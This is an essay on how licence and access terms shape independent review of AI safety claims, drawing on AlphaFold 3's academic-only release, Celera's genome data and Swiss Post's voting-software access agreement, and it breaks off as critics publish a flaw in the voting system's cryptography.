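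Working inside a company doesn't give evaluators the right to publish. The value of the company's promises depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they can warn the public even if the company disagrees. An evaluator who sees everything but needs permission to speak may improve the company's decisions while giving outsiders little new information. Evaluators who work beside the developers every day for a long time may also come to share their assumptions.

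Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body that would evaluate models from outside the companies, according to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become compulsory. The body would consult AI companies when designing its first tests and eventually keep its own tests secret. Some companies already allowed about 30 days for testing in 2025. The main gain would be that a company could no longer choose a lenient evaluator.

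Laws have begun to require some disclosure but still let companies withhold information for commercial reasons. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

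SB 53 allows developers to redact information for both commercial and safety reasons. They must justify each redaction, which could let readers tell the two kinds apart if developers do more than repeat the words of the statute. The law does not require developers to release their methods or test data, or to let outsiders repeat their tests. Readers may learn that evaluators took part, but not what they would have written without company review.

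Companies may sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, unless a company has shown that a model is comparably safe to an earlier one or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get enough time, computing power and information, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their test prompts without permission, which keeps it from training the model to pass the tests.

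The institute's list of provisions includes strict confidentiality for evaluators but no right to publish. Signatories give fuller reports to the EU's AI Office than to the public. They need to publish summaries only where doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. Officials there may therefore be able to check safety claims that university researchers and rival companies' engineers cannot.

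## AlphaFold 3, released for academic use only

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and of the complexes they form with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its release closely parallels the licensing of AI safety tools, because Google DeepMind published a scientific claim about the model while its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was selling drug-design work based on the same method.

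### Publication without code

The journal Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. DeepMind had released the weights of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, for non-commercial use and later loosened the licence, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. For AlphaFold 3, readers got only pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but cannot be run, and a free web server for non-commercial use.

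Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the paper's peer reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. They did not show him the revised paper before it appeared, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN.

Dunbrack was one of ten scientists who then wrote to the journal. Their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), argued that nobody outside the company could verify the paper's broad claims. The server allowed ten predictions a day and offered a fixed list of small molecules. Users could not enter a new drug-like molecule, so they could not test one of the paper's central claims.

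DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20 predictions a day. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* calculated that a dozen students could run about 7,000 a month. That is a fair answer to the complaint about quantity, but extra accounts would not have let anyone enter a molecule missing from the server's list.

In their letter, Wankowicz and colleagues estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. If the rebuilt model then did worse than the paper reported, readers would not know whether the paper was wrong or the rebuilders had made a mistake. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company using a journal's reputation to support results that nobody could reproduce. They thought the paper's level of disclosure suited an announcement on a company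 website.

After more than 500 scientists had signed, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised on X to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. By the end of May, more than 1,000 had signed. The protest probably helped, although DeepMind's vice-president of research, Pushmeet Kohli, wrote that the team was already working on a release.

The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) dates the release to 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but researchers had to apply for the weights. The same day, IPKat, an intellectual property blog, complained in *AlphaFold* (2024) that the six months had passed and the code had not appeared.

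### The editor's reason and the company's reason

Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal's policy on sharing code allows exceptions. She said that editors consider many factors, including biosecurity, and that authors can provide pseudocode instead. Her answer suggested that the code was restricted because of possible hazards.

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for limiting access. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, quotes Kohli as saying the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, found no statement in which DeepMind cited biosecurity as a reason.

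On the day of the launch, DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the model "can be safely released" and did not materially raise risk compared with similar tools already available. The company had consulted more than 50 experts. This conclusion accompanied a server that DeepMind controlled and where it planned to try screening users' requests, so it does not prove that giving everyone the weights would have been safe. But it makes biosecurity a weak explanation for refusing to show the code to a peer reviewer.

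Johnson compares the release of AlphaFold 3 with that of AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. DeepMind published AlphaMissense's code in 2023 but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Other scientists could check the method by rebuilding the model, but doing so was slow and expensive enough to hinder casual misuse. If biosecurity had been the worry with AlphaFold 3, DeepMind could have done the same.

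Nature also defended its decision in an editorial on 22 May 2024, noting that private organisations fund most of the world's research and that much of this work never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. It argued that journals should work with companies so that more of them submit their research. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, replied that Nature was applying a double standard, since it expects academics to provide their code.

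The editorial's argument is reasonable, because a company that dislikes a journal's rules can choose not to publish. But the journal could have required DeepMind to let the reviewers run the code under a confidentiality agreement, without releasing it to the public. That would have done Isomorphic Labs very little harm, and readers would have known that somebody independent had tested the model.

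### Who may use the weights, and for what

Through a request form, Google DeepMind offers the AlphaFold 3 weights free for non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations, such as universities, research institutes, charities, news organisations and government bodies. Google decides each request at its sole discretion and aims to respond within two to three business days. Unlike the Creative Commons definition of non-commercial use, these terms restrict who may use the model as well as what they may use it for, so a drug company cannot test it even if it only wants to publish the result.

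Approved researchers may share the weights only within their own organisation. Some universities are stricter. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3*, a guide for users of its computing cluster, tells researchers to get their own copies of the weights from Google so that they understand the legal limits.

Researchers may publish, share and adapt the structures the model predicts. They must mark any changes and tell recipients that Google's output terms still apply. Neither they nor the recipients may use the structures in commercial activities. According to a training course from EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, users also may not put structures from the web server into docking or screening tools, which estimate how well candidate drugs fit a protein.

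The terms also ban using outputs to train a similar structure-prediction model. Without this ban, a rival could run AlphaFold 3 on many proteins and train a cheaper imitation on its predictions. The ban hardly limits ordinary testing, since a reviewer can compare predictions with laboratory measurements without training a model. But it prevents researchers from using AlphaFold 3's outputs to improve an open replacement.

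Google has loosened the terms for the code, which the model's repository page now puts under Apache 2.0, although the request form still describes a non-commercial licence. A company can therefore run and modify the program, but it needs weights from somewhere else. To train its own, it would have to write the training code, because the repository covers only inference (making predictions with a trained model).

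The restriction now depends mainly on a contract. Everyone who gets the weights from Google has accepted its terms, so Google may be able to enforce those terms even if copyright does not protect model weights. Each file also contains an identifier linked to the request, which could help Google trace a leaked copy.

Google would find it much harder to detect an approved user who secretly worked for a company. IPKat points out that a drug needs years of laboratory testing whatever software was used to find it, and that its developer need not name that software to regulators or in a patent application. Google might never learn that someone had broken the terms, so the restriction mainly hinders companies that obey them.

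Reviewers gained some privacy when DeepMind released the weights. The law firm Foley Hoag's guide *The AI Tools Speeding Up Drug Discovery Come With Risky Fine Print* (2026) says Google may record the sequences people enter on the server and the structures they get back. Researchers with the weights can instead run tests on their own computers, without showing the developer which examples they chose.

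### A university laboratory with a company sponsor

Suppose a biotechnology company pays a university laboratory to design a protein that binds to a disease target. The laboratory is academic, but AlphaFold 3's terms forbid research on behalf of a commercial organisation. Foley Hoag discusses a nearly identical case and concludes that the project may not count as non-commercial if the sponsor gets rights to the results. The output terms separately forbid any use that gives a company rights in the outputs or anything derived from them. Sponsors often ask for an option to license the laboratory's inventions, so an ordinary clause in the funding contract could put the laboratory in breach.

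If the company made a donation instead, with no rights to the results and no say over the research, the laboratory could probably use AlphaFold 3 and publish what it found. The company could read the paper, but it could not use the predicted structures in its own drug programme.

The restriction is a bigger obstacle to review when a drug company wants to know how accurate AlphaFold 3 is. Drug companies have measured many structures that they never published, and these make excellent test cases because the model cannot have seen them in training. But a laboratory paid by the company to run the test would be working on the company's behalf, so the restriction would still apply. The laboratory could instead propose the study itself, ask the company to donate the structures, and publish the error rate. The company would then have to reveal something about its unpublished compounds in return for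 predictions it could not use commercially, and it might well refuse.

Other developers' terms are clearer about company-funded research. According to Foley Hoag, the academic licence for Schrödinger's chemistry software permits basic research funded by a company if the company has no commercial or proprietary interest in the outcome. EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use*, which cover another set of protein models, explicitly mention company-funded research. Schrödinger also requires academic users to disclose their results publicly unless they pay for a full commercial licence. A safety developer could adopt the same condition for reviewers, so that free access always produced public evidence.

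Monash University recommends legal advice for any AlphaFold 3 project that "has, or may have, commercial interests". A large university can provide that advice, but a small research group may choose another model instead.

### What independent tests found

University researchers published a demanding test of AlphaFold 3 and three rebuilt models within three months of getting the weights. *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar et al., 2025) introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules that became public after the period covered by the models' training data. The researchers sorted the complexes by how closely they resembled examples from that period. All four models were much less accurate on complexes with less resemblance to those examples, which suggested that they relied heavily on memorisation.

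The server could not have supported this study. It did not accept every molecule, and at ten a day, the 2,600 predictions would have taken more than eight months.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran an adversarial test on AlphaFold 3 and similar models. They altered the sequence of an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket, removing the chemical groups that hold it there. The models still tended to place ATP in the same pocket. A test on ordinary proteins would probably have missed this failure.

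These weaknesses matter to drug designers, who often work on molecules unlike any known example. Isomorphic Labs acknowledged in February 2026 that benchmarks had revealed an accuracy gap on unfamiliar structures, though it was introducing its newer system, IsoDDE, and so had a reason to stress the older model's limits. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports the company's figures for the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of them, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3, which puts AlphaFold 3 below 24%.

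DeepMind had reported a success rate of about 76% on PoseBusters, an older benchmark of proteins with drug-like molecules. Both figures can be right because PoseBusters contains many complexes that resemble the training examples. But a drug company that expected a 76% success rate on an entirely new type of target would have been badly misled, and outsiders could not have warned it because they had access only to the server.

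The November 2024 terms allowed academics to do this work but excluded drug companies, which had the unpublished structures and the strongest practical interest in the answer.

### The rebuilt models

Competitors and academics had begun rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the paper before DeepMind released the code. CBIRT, a bioinformatics site, lists versions from the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery, plus a partial one from Ligo Biosciences. The table covers the main models that companies are allowed to use.

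| Model | Developer | First release | Licence | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Apache 2.0, though the weights were at first non-commercial | 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 (developer's figures) |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | MIT | Similar to AlphaFold 3 (developers' claim) |
| Protenix | ByteDance | Late 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Similar to AlphaFold 3 (developer's claim) |
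| Boltz-2 | MIT and the drug company Recursion | June 2025 | MIT | Far below AlphaFold 3 on antibodies (Isomorphic Labs' test) |

The work required a lot of resources by academic standards. Ouyang reports in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that a small team of students and researchers at MIT built the model in four months, which matches the open letter's estimate of "months of effort". One developer said the project was bigger than anything the laboratory had done before in data, training and computing. The team had to get computing power from the US Department of Energy and Genesis Therapeutics, a drug company.

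Other drug companies besides Genesis also helped. Understanding AI reports that several funded OpenFold, AlQuraishi's project to reproduce the AlphaFold models openly, because they did not want to depend on Google. By excluding these companies, DeepMind had given them a reason to fund a competitor to its model. In return for their funding, they get early access and some influence over the research priorities. OpenFold later releases its models to everyone, with the code and training data.

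The models' own developers made the claims of equal accuracy, and whether those claims hold depends on the test. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs compared three systems on 334 unfamiliar pairs of antibodies and the molecules they attach to. It reported that IsoDDE made very accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, which implies that AlphaFold 3 made them about 8.6 times as often as Boltz-2.

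The gap is less certain than the ratio suggests. IsoDDE can have succeeded on at most all 334 pairs, so Boltz-2 can have succeeded on at most 16, and a few more successes would have changed the ratio considerably. The company also chose the test and the strict threshold, and it competes with the developers of Boltz-2. Still, it had no obvious reason to flatter AlphaFold 3, the model it wanted IsoDDE to surpass. The rebuilt model probably remained well behind the original on antibodies.

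### How far rebuilding replaces access

A drug company that wants to predict how a small molecule binds can reasonably use a rebuilt model instead of AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2 may even be more useful, since it also estimates how strongly the molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not. Rebuilt models appear to be much poorer substitutes for antibodies.

Rebuilding also helps reviewers study the method. Boltz-1's developers released their training code, so other scientists can change the training data and see what the model learns. AlQuraishi's group had done this with its version of AlphaFold 2 and found that a model trained only on one common protein shape, the helix, could still predict the rough geometry of another, the sheet. DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3 contains no training code, so scientists cannot use it to run such an experiment.

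A drug company could also have discovered the problem with unfamiliar molecules by testing Boltz-1. The rebuilt models shared that weakness with AlphaFold 3, probably because they use similar methods and training data. But nobody could have known this without testing AlphaFold 3 as well. A reviewer who had only Boltz-2 and assumed that AlphaFold 3 performed similarly would have badly underestimated it on antibodies.

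The difference would matter even more for a safety classifier. An attack may work on a rebuilt classifier but fail against the one protecting real users, or the reverse. Rebuilding can show that a published method is sound, but checking a company's claim about its own product still requires testing that product.

Open replacements may not stay open either. A company called Boltz now controls the Boltz models, and Benchling's *Third-Party Model Terms* set separate conditions for customers who use them through Benchling's research software. Boltz cannot withdraw the versions it has already released under the MIT licence, but it could keep later ones private. Other developers may still release open models. Toolome's directory entry *OpenDDE* describes a structure-prediction model released in July 2026 under Apache 2.0.

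### How long the lead lasted

By its developers' measurements, Chai-1 matched AlphaFold 3 on small molecules four months after the Nature paper, and Boltz-1 gave companies an unrestricted alternative after about six months. On antibodies, AlphaFold 3 apparently kept its lead over Boltz-2 until at least February 2026, 21 months after publication. The restriction kept drug companies from using that advantage, but it does not explain why the rebuilt models were worse. Their developers may have lacked training details that the paper did not convey, or enough computing power to match AlphaFold 3's training.

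It is hard to say how much money the restriction earned. IPKat argued that Eli Lilly and Novartis would probably not have paid for a tool that everyone could soon use for free. That is plausible, but both companies had agreed to work with Isomorphic Labs before the paper came out, and they were also paying for its expertise in drug design.

Isomorphic Labs continued to attract money after free alternatives appeared. It announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) and a research collaboration with the drug company MSD two days later. By then it was promoting IsoDDE, which it keeps proprietary. Customers and investors were paying for something newer than the published model, so their interest does not show that the restriction on AlphaFold 3 was either necessary or useless.

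Isomorphic Labs published a technical report on IsoDDE on its own website, without releasing the model. The open letter had said that a company website was the right place for claims nobody could reproduce, and this time no journal endorsed the results by publishing them. But academics can download AlphaFold 3 and measure its failures, while they have no way to check the 50% that the company reported for IsoDDE.

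## Celera's genome data, free to academics and licensed to companies

In February 2001, 23 years before AlphaFold 3, the American company Celera Genomics published its draft of the human genome in *Science* under similar terms. The draft gave the sequence of about 2.9 billion chemical letters in human DNA. Academics could use the data for free, while companies needed a licence to make money from it. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that the restriction reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30%.

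### The agreement between Celera and Science

Celera competed with the Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990 and posted its sequences on an open website within 24 hours of producing them. Celera started in 1998 and planned to sell access to its database. Journals expected authors to deposit DNA sequences in a public archive such as GenBank, where rival database companies could have copied them. The journal *Science* let Celera keep its data on the company's own website.

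Academics who registered and promised not to pass the data to competing database companies could download a limited amount each week. Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* puts the limit at one million letters. At that rate, one person would have needed about 56 years to download the whole genome. Researchers who wanted a full copy on disc needed the co-signature of a senior university official, according to California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online*. Academics could publish and patent their discoveries.

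Company scientists could also examine the data for free if they signed an agreement not to redistribute it or commercialise their results. A company that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Williams reports that drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for Celera's data, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Times Higher Education reported that British universities were about to sign six-figure deals, which suggests that the free access did not suit laboratories that used the data heavily. The buyers knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003, but Craig Venter, Celera's head, said the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it".

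These terms were less restrictive for reviewers than AlphaFold 3's, which exclude company scientists altogether. In a statement quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Celera Submits Genome Draft*, Science argued that any scientist could check the paper's conclusions, and that its policy concerned access to data, not later commercial use. The journal also held a complete copy of the data so it could hold Celera to the agreement.

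### Why biologists objected

The most detailed objection came from two researchers in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Birney and Eddy (2000), in *An open letter to bioinformatics researchers*, accepted that Celera could keep its data secret or sell it, but blamed the journal *Science* for giving the company credit for a scientific paper without the usual requirement to deposit the data. They thought the editors had in mind biologists who study one gene at a time and need only a short stretch of sequence. Bioinformatics researchers compare sequences on a large scale, and their results are often databases that contain those sequences, so a ban on redistribution could prevent them from publishing. Even a web page of sequences supporting a paper might lead to a lawsuit for breach of contract.

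Birney and Eddy also worried about discoveries that depend on having everyone's data in one place. Russ Doolittle had found that a cancer gene in a virus closely resembled a normal gene involved in cell growth. He could find this only because he had collected published sequences into a single database. If every company set its own terms, nobody could legally assemble such a database.

Some of the people Science had consulted also had doubts. Smaglik (2000) reported that Harold Varmus, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health and one of the journal's advisers, asked what would happen when an academic wanted to publish a result but withhold some of the data. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had welcomed the deal as a way to draw company data into the open, but then said that the terms for privately funded scientists looked unworkable. Leaders of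 the public project avoided the argument in public, but NHGRI's archive note *Science (Magazine)/Celera, 2000* (2000) records that the project's consortium wrote to warn the journal against letting authors withhold key results from part of the scientific community.

Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, conceded in the Los Angeles Times' *Deal on Publishing Genome Paper Criticized* (2000) that a single archive would be better. But he argued that Celera was releasing data it might otherwise have shown only to subscribers. Nature later defended its AlphaFold 3 decision in much the same way. The argument is stronger for Celera, because outsiders received the underlying data when the paper appeared.

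The fear of a precedent was at least partly justified. *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002) reports that Science let the company Syngenta keep its rice genome data in a private database the following year. Russo reports in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* that Kennedy called the Celera deal "an aberration" but would not rule out repeating it.

Celera lost its hold on each gene once the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera closed its subscription service in 2005 and released its human, mouse and rat data to the public on 1 July. *Celera moves genome data from fee to free* (Open Access News, 2005) quotes a company spokesman calling the decision "pure cost-benefit analysis", because subscriptions no longer brought in enough to justify running the service.

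### How Williams measured the loss

Of the 27,882 genes in the study, 1,682 (6%) were at first available only from Celera. Williams tracked research on all the genes until 2009, using a catalogue of published links between genes and traits, such as diseases, and a directory of laboratories that offer genetic tests. The table compares Celera's genes with the 2,851 others first sequenced in 2001. The last column adjusts for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 and gives the remaining gap as a share of the average for all genes.

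| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The unadjusted figures exaggerate the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising from the start. Williams confirmed this by counting papers published between 1970 and 2000, which showed that Celera's genes had already attracted less attention. Adjusting for those papers reduced the gap from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33. When she also adjusted for each gene's position on the chromosomes, the gaps in the last column fell to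 between 12% and 28%.

Old papers may not capture everything that made a gene look promising, so Williams also followed the same genes over time to see whether research increased once their sequences became public. Because this compares each gene with itself, a lasting difference in promise can't explain the result. While only Celera had a gene's sequence, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year, a reduction equal to 45% of the average. The gene was also 8 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait. Publications rose in the first year after release and stayed higher. If scientists had only been holding back finished papers until the restriction ended, the rise would have been brief.

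Her last test used only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes it would reach first. The main difference between the two groups was therefore that the later genes spent an extra year under Celera's terms. Both groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but the genes released in 2003 continued to have fewer known links to traits. This pattern is consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research. The comparison is the fairest of the three because the timing looks close to random, but its results are less precise. The gap in known links was significant at the 5% level only in 2007 and 2008.

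The headline figure of 20 to 30% therefore roughly summarizes estimates that range from 12% to 45%, depending on the outcome and the statistical test. Williams also calculates from the unadjusted gaps that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if they had matched the other genes sequenced in 2001. The adjusted gaps imply roughly 440 to 550 more papers and just over 20 more diagnostic tests.

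Science as a whole may have lost less than this, because some researchers who avoided Celera's genes probably studied others instead. The study also takes Celera's existence as given. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, which many observers credit to the competition. If Celera started only because it expected to sell restricted data, the restriction may have brought forward research on the whole genome. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have had advantages over the restriction. For example, a government could have paid Celera to release its genes.

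### Why free access did not protect academic research

Celera placed no formal limits on academic research, yet the number of papers fell. Williams offers several explanations, based partly on informal conversations. One scientist did not know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Many academics hoped their research would lead to products, so they could not be sure the exemption covered them. An academic who wanted only to publish might still have worried about being sued, since anyone who opened the data had accepted Celera's terms.

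Companies had other reasons to stay away. To negotiate a licence, a company had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own genetic products and could have copied it. Celera also seems to have negotiated most licences after the other company had spent money on research, which weakened that company's bargaining position. Williams does not measure how much each of these problems contributed.

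A study of laboratory mice gives better evidence that easier terms for academics increase research. DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice, and agreements with the NIH in the late 1990s made the mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to specific papers and compared later research on the mice covered by the agreements with later research on other mice. It used a method called difference-in-differences. If research on the covered mice grew by 50% and research on the others by 20%, for example, the method would attribute only the extra 30 percentage points to the agreements.

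According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on the other mice. Murray and colleagues report that new researchers entered the field and explored more varied questions. Scientists created no fewer new engineered mice afterwards, so looser restrictions did not reduce invention in this case. But the agreements eased terms only for academics, so DuPont could presumably still charge companies.

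### Why gene patents had less effect

Patents also restrict commercial use, but the evidence that they reduce later research is weaker. Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge?*, studied 169 discoveries that scientists had published and patented. Each patent was granted after the paper appeared, so Murray and Stern could compare citations before and after the grant. They used unpatented papers from the same journal to estimate how citations would have changed anyway. After the grant, the citation rate fell by 9 to 17%. The drop grew over the years and was especially large for papers by public-sector researchers.

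Williams later studied gene patents directly with Bhaven Sampat. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), they matched the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would therefore have hidden any harm from patents, whereas a simple comparison exaggerated the harm from Celera's restrictions.

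To deal with this, Sampat and Williams compared genes from successful patent applications with genes from rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, as Ouellette (2015) notes in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. If applications are assigned to examiners more or less by chance, genes that went to a lenient examiner should differ from the rest only in being patented more often. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research and investment.

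This is stronger evidence about patents than Murray and Stern's result, because a rejected application is more comparable to a successful one than an unpatented paper is to a patented discovery. Citations are also only an intermediate measure, as Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) points out. Researchers might cite a paper less without doing less work on its subject.

The absence of a patent effect is consistent with the Celera result, because Celera restricted access to the data itself. Patent applicants must disclose the invention, so other scientists can read the sequence and, in practice, work with it unless the owner notices and objects. Scientists had to agree to a contract before they could get Celera's data.

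A survey of biomedical researchers in late 2004 supports this explanation. It sampled 1,125 academics, according to Pollock's summary of *View from the Bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005). Only 5% of academic laboratory scientists regularly checked for patents on work related to their own, as The Scientist's *Tying Up Science* reports. *View from the Bench* found that scientists' requests for research materials were less likely to succeed when scientific competition was stronger or the material was a drug. Whether the material was patented made no detectable difference. So academics mostly ignored patents but could not ignore a supplier's refusal to send something they needed. Williams cites the group's surveys as evidence that restricted access to materials, data and software changes which projects scientists choose.

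Another possible explanation is that scientists avoided a gene as soon as somebody applied for a patent on it. Comparing successful and rejected applications would then miss the harm, because research would have suffered in both cases. An average effect near zero could also hide serious harm to research on a few important genes.

### How far the results apply to safety claims

None of these studies counted the errors that reviewers found. Most of the papers in Williams's data were about what genes do, and few would have set out to check Celera's sequences for errors. The best check on Celera's accuracy was probably the public project, which sequenced the same genes again. Commercial safety classifiers are unlikely to all get a similar check, because a public body would have to rebuild every one.

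Still, people often discover errors while trying to build on a result. A laboratory that developed a diagnostic test from a faulty sequence would have had a good chance of noticing the fault, just as a company that uses a classifier in its own chatbot will see some of the attacks the classifier misses. If restrictions reduced the number of people checking a classifier by 20 to 30%, the forty reviewers in the earlier invented example would become 28 to 32, and their chance of finding the flaw would fall from 87% to between 76% and 81%. That is a much smaller drop than the one caused by cutting the reviewers to ten. The loss could be greater under an academics-only notice, though, since Celera allowed company scientists to examine its data.

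The reasons for the loss probably apply to AI safety more directly than the size of the loss does. A professor may choose a different classifier to study if it's unclear whether "academic review permitted" covers a student with a part-time job at a technology company. A ban on redistribution could stop reviewers from publishing the altered files that prove their point, as Birney and Eddy feared for sequence data. Easier terms could also bring in newcomers, as they did for DuPont's mice, and make reviewers less likely to all miss the same flaws.

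A developer who wants revenue could rely on a patent instead of a contract. It could publish the classifier for anyone to download and charge companies that put it into products. Academics would probably test it as freely as they studied patented genes. Company engineers might be more cautious because their employers have more to lose from a patent suit, so the developer should also promise not to sue anyone for testing. This approach would not work if the classifier does not qualify for a patent or is dangerous to release.

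Delay could do more harm in AI safety than it did in genomics. Researchers could still study the genes that Celera had held for an extra year, even if knowledge about them lagged. A developer may replace a safety classifier within a year, so reviewers who wait that long could be testing a version that is no longer in use.

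## Swiss Post's voting software, opened for inspection only

A Swiss voting system provides more direct evidence than Celera's genome data about whether restrictive terms keep reviewers from finding errors. In February 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the source code of its new internet voting software under terms that let people inspect it but not use it commercially. Within five weeks, researchers had shown that the software's main safety claim was false. One team had refused to accept the terms and worked from a copy that someone else had posted online.

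### What Swiss Post claimed

People who vote online can't tell whether malware on their computer changes their vote before sending it, or whether the servers that collect the votes change it afterwards. Swiss Post promised that its new system, sVote 2.1, would reveal both kinds of fraud. The Spanish company Scytl had written the software.

Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* explains the two safeguards. For individual verifiability, each voter receives by post a sheet of secret codes, one for every possible answer. After voting, the voter compares the codes on the screen with those on the sheet. Malware that turned a yes into a no would not have the code for yes, so the voter should notice. Universal verifiability resembles a recount of paper ballots. The servers produce a mathematical proof that they counted the votes they received, and the electoral authorities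 check it.

Together, the two are called "complete verifiability". According to *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, the guarantee should hold as long as at least one server component is honest, so bribing one administrator or taking over one server should not be enough to change a result unnoticed. The claim also determined how widely Swiss Post could offer the system. The previous version, which had only individual verifiability, was approved for up to 50% of voters. Swiss Post wanted to offer the new one to all voters in the cantons that chose it.

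The Federal Chancellery, which regulates electronic voting in Switzerland, had issued an ordinance requiring the source code of such systems to be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet". The ordinance let anyone examine, modify, compile and run the code "for ideational purposes", which roughly means for research or the public interest rather than for profit. It also let anyone publish studies of the code, including critical ones, but Swiss Post could still restrict commercial use.

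### The 2019 access agreement

People who wanted the code from Swiss Post had to register and accept its *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*. The agreement repeated the rights in the ordinance and added conditions to them.

Under the agreement, only private individuals acting on their own responsibility could register, which excluded companies, universities, governments, and people acting as employees or civil servants. A professor could presumably sign as a private person, but would then bear any liability personally. Each member of a team had to register separately, and nobody was allowed to share the code or their means of access. Swiss Post logged every visit to the repository.

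Registered researchers could run and modify the code and publish studies, but could not use the code for any commercial purpose, including "the provision of services". A security consultant hired by a canton to examine the software would therefore seem to have needed a separate licence.

The conditions on publishing were the most restrictive. A researcher who found a flaw had to report it confidentially, wait for Swiss Post and Scytl, the joint owners of the code, to acknowledge the report, and then stay silent until 45 days after their last exchange about the flaw. Many companies ask for a delay so that they can fix a problem before attackers learn of it, but the delay usually runs from the first report. Under this agreement, every further message restarted the 45 days, and the owners could set a longer period with no maximum. A reviewer deciding whether to sign had to consider that an owner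 acting in bad faith could keep a report quiet until after an election by continuing to ask questions. There is no evidence that Swiss Post intended this, and Haines and colleagues later thanked it for the "civilised way" it received their analysis.

The agreement also prohibited any action "intended to negatively affect the reputation" of the owners, electoral authorities or suppliers of election technology. Proof that an election system doesn't work will damage its maker's reputation. The word "intended" should have protected a researcher who only wanted to inform voters, but the researcher might have had to argue this in a court in Bern.

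Scytl (2019) defended the official channel on 22 February, after unofficial copies of the code began to circulate. It argued that nobody could be sure an unofficial copy was genuine, and that a single channel would save it from answering the same question repeatedly. Both are fair points. It also said that hundreds of people had accepted the agreement, that nobody had found a vulnerability in the cryptographic protocols, and that critics outside the official channel had mostly misunderstood those protocols. On 12 March, three of those critics published a vulnerability in the cryptography.

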